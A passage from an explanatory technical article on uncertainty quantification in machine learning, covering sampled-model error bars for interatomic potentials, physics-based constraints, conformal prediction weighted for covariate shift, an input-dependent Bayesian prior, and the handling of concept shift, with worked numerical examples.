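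Perez and colleagues then computed properties that were not in the training data. In every case summarised below, the reference calculation lay within the range of the 500 models' predictions. If the standard deviations were right and the errors Gaussian, the values in the last column would be about 0.8.

| Property of tungsten | Average error divided by predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Energy of other crystal structures | 1.21 |
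| Volume of other crystal structures | 0.52 |
| Stiffness under compression | 0.89 |
| Energy of extra atoms in the crystal | 0.99 |
| Energy of surfaces | 0.24 |

For surfaces, the predicted standard deviation was about three times too large, which is conservative but would make a good prediction look unreliable. For the energies of other crystal structures, the predicted standard deviation was somewhat too small.

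These tests also show an advantage of sampling models over conformal prediction. The energy of a defect is the difference between the energies of two similar structures, and the model's errors on the two partly cancel. Separate conformal intervals for the two energies do not show how much the errors cancel. Each sampled model predicts both energies, so the spread of the differences across the 500 models accounts for the cancellation.

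The tungsten potential is linear in its parameters, although its features are complicated functions of the atoms' positions, so none of these results comes from a Bayesian neural network. Perez and colleagues also tested MACE-MPA-0, a neural network that covers most of the chemical elements. They kept its weights fixed, added a linear correction with 256 parameters based on the network's internal features, and applied the method to that correction. They used half of a large materials database for training and half for testing, and 1% of the test energies fell outside the range.

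Only the correction has a distribution in this test, so MACE-MPA-0 is not a Bayesian neural network here. As in last-layer methods, all the sampled models share internal features. But the interval's width comes from the errors on the training points, so it includes errors that those features cannot remove. Extending the method to all of a network's weights would require an efficient way to fit each training point exactly, which Swinburne and Perez describe as the central challenge.

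### Adding physical constraints

Some models inside the box make impossible predictions, such as that a stable crystal falls apart. In *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (November 2026), Simmons, Swinburne and colleagues also say that the original error bars can be too wide. Their version imposes physical constraints on each exact fit, then rejects any model drawn from the box that violates them.

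They tested it on aluminium, requiring every vibration of the crystal to have a real frequency. An imaginary frequency would mean that a tiny disturbance grows and destroys the crystal. With a small potential of 91 parameters, only 7.2% of the models drawn from the box satisfied the constraint, compared with 95% for a potential of 684 parameters. The constraint also improved the best-fitting small potential. In a simulation at 200 kelvin, where each atom should have 12 nearest neighbours, the average was 9.46 without the constraint and about 12 with it.

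Simmons and colleagues also applied constraints to a MACE neural network trained on aluminium. They refitted only the readout layer, which turns the network's features into energies, so this was not a Bayesian neural network either. They required the crystal's predicted elastic constants, which describe its stiffness, to be within 1% of measured values. The error bars on these constants became much narrower, while the predicted energy barriers for moving atoms hardly changed.

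Here the narrow intervals for the elastic constants come from the experiment rather than the network, so they are as reliable as the measurements and the choice of 1%. Simmons and colleagues argue that the constraint does not hide misspecification of these constants, because the model can reproduce the measured values. In their tests, they do not report how often the constrained range contains new energies or forces, so the evidence for its coverage is weaker than the evidence for the original method's coverage.

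### Weighting the calibration cases after a covariate shift

After a covariate shift, old calibration cases are still useful, but in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects this by weighting each case by

$$v(x)=\frac{\text{density of input } x \text{ in use}}{\text{density of input } x \text{ in the calibration data}}$$

The user divides each weight by the total weight of the calibration cases and the new case. The user then sorts the cases by the ratio of error to stated standard deviation and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest ratio, until they reach 90%. The ratio at which they do sets the width of the interval. The new case's ratio is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, as the formula in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) shows.

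For example, suppose 20% of the calibration days in a model of electricity use were cold, but half of the days in use will be. Cold days get a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and mild days 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Suppose also that the errors are Gaussian and match their stated size on mild days but are twice as large on cold ones. With many calibration cases, the results are:

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
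| Multiple of the stated standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Coverage on mild days | 95% | 99% |
| Coverage on cold days | 68% | 81% |
| Overall coverage after the shift | 82% | 90% |

Weighting restores the overall coverage, but on cold days the intervals still miss the true value almost twice as often as stated. The guarantee still applies only to the average over inputs, now taken in their new proportions.

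Weighting makes the calibration less precise. With 159 mild and 40 cold days, a common rule of thumb gives an effective sample size of about 127 instead of 199. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that this loss makes the actual coverage more variable. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives limits on coverage for a particular calibration set. These limits depend on how much the weights vary, especially for the inputs with the largest weights, rather than on the single largest weight.

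An input that was very rare in the calibration data gets a very large weight. In the 199-day example, if a new case's weight exceeded about 22, the remaining weights could not add up to 90% of the total, and the interval would be infinite. An infinite interval correctly reflects that there are almost no comparable calibration cases, but it does not help anyone make a decision.

The exact guarantee also requires the user to know the ratio of the densities. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a population whose demographic make-up changes, where official figures might supply the ratio. Otherwise the user can estimate it from unlabelled new inputs, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. Coverage then depends on how accurate the estimate is. For blurred photographs, a classifier might separate the old and new inputs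 almost perfectly, which would make the weights nearly useless.

### A prior that depends on the new input

The weights in an ordinary Bayesian network have the same posterior whether the new input is familiar or strange. In June 2025, Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, proposed a prior that depends on the training inputs and on the new input $x_*$:

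$$p(w\mid x_{1:n},x_*)\propto\exp\left(\int\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y\mid x_i,w)+\log p(y\mid x_*,w)\Big]\,dy\right)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, the integral is a sum over the two outcomes. If the network gives "yes" a probability of $r$ at the new input, that input contributes $\log r+\log(1-r)$ to the log prior. This is −1.4 when $r$ is 50% and −4.6 when it is 99%. Other things being equal, weights that predict 50% at the new input have 25 times the prior probability of weights that predict 99%. Where the training data don't determine a weight, the prior favours values that give less confident predictions at the new input. The prior that Izmailov and colleagues proposed for this problem instead makes the network insensitive to the new variation.

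The formula also discourages confident predictions at the training inputs. If a flexible network is trained on a single "yes" at some input, the likelihood and prior together are proportional to $r^2(1-r)$, which peaks at a predicted probability of 67%. In the experiments, Slavutsky and Blei reduced this effect by multiplying the Kullback–Leibler term by between 0.001 and 0.01. With a multiplier of 0.005, the peak moves to 99.5%. However, shrinking the term also weakens the prior's response to the new input and, as in other variational methods, narrows the posterior.

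A second network computes the posterior. It takes the new input and a summary of the training inputs, and returns a Gaussian distribution for the weights of the last layer. It has to learn how predictions degrade under a shift without any shifted data, so it trains on many small random samples from the training set, some of which differ from the full set by chance.

They prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the future inputs, provided those inputs come only from regions the training data cover. That can take very many samples. Suppose one kind of input makes up 20% of the training data but will make up half of the inputs in use. A random sample of 20 inputs contains at least ten of that kind only 0.26% of the time. A batch of 30 such samples, the number used in the tests on artificial data, has about a 7% chance of including a sample with at least ten, although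 training draws a new batch at every step.

Those tests compared the method with three others that widen the interval according to distance from the training data. One test used a straight-line relation whose noise grew with the input, and the test inputs extended to twice the training range. The new method's typical error was 0.068, against 0.081 for the best competitor, and only the new method reproduced the growing noise. In a classification test with the middle of the input range missing from training, it tied for the best accuracy at 90.0% and had the lowest calibration error, 1.1 percentage points against 1.8 for the next best.

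Slavutsky and Blei also ran nine tests on real data, using corrupted photographs, portraits and tables of measurements. Their method was the most accurate on the images and had the lowest error or a similar one on the tables. They reported only accuracy and error for these tests, not calibration or coverage, so the evidence that the intervals are better comes from two artificial problems, each with a network of eight hidden units.

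### Why concept shift needs new information

Weighted conformal prediction and the adaptive prior both assume that the outcome still depends on the input as it did in the old data. A change in that relation does not affect the old data or the new inputs, so no method that uses only these can adjust the interval for it.

The building in the earlier example uses 10 units on average, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the owner might install equipment that adds 3 units. To contain 95% of outcomes whether or not the owner installs it, the interval would have to run from about 9.2 to 13.8. If the equipment could add 30 units, the upper end would have to be almost 41.

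Outside knowledge can limit the possibilities. If the owner knows from the manufacturer that the equipment draws between 0 and 3 units, the interval from 9.2 to 13.8 has at least 95% coverage for any true draw in that range. This guarantee depends on the manufacturer's range being correct.

New labelled outcomes usually allow a much narrower interval. Suppose the equipment adds 1 unit, and the user applies conformal prediction to readings taken after the installation. The old predictions are now 1 unit too low, so the 90% interval grows to about 10 ± 1.6. This interval has the right coverage but is about twice as wide as necessary. The user can instead first add the average error of some new readings to the prediction, and then use other new readings to set the width. This gives an interval of about 11 ± 0.85.

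A small number of readings gives only a rough correction. When 19 readings are used to set the width, coverage still averages 90%, but there is an 8% chance that a particular set of 19 gives an interval that covers less than 80% of future outcomes. If the relation changes again, the user has to collect new readings and repeat the correction.
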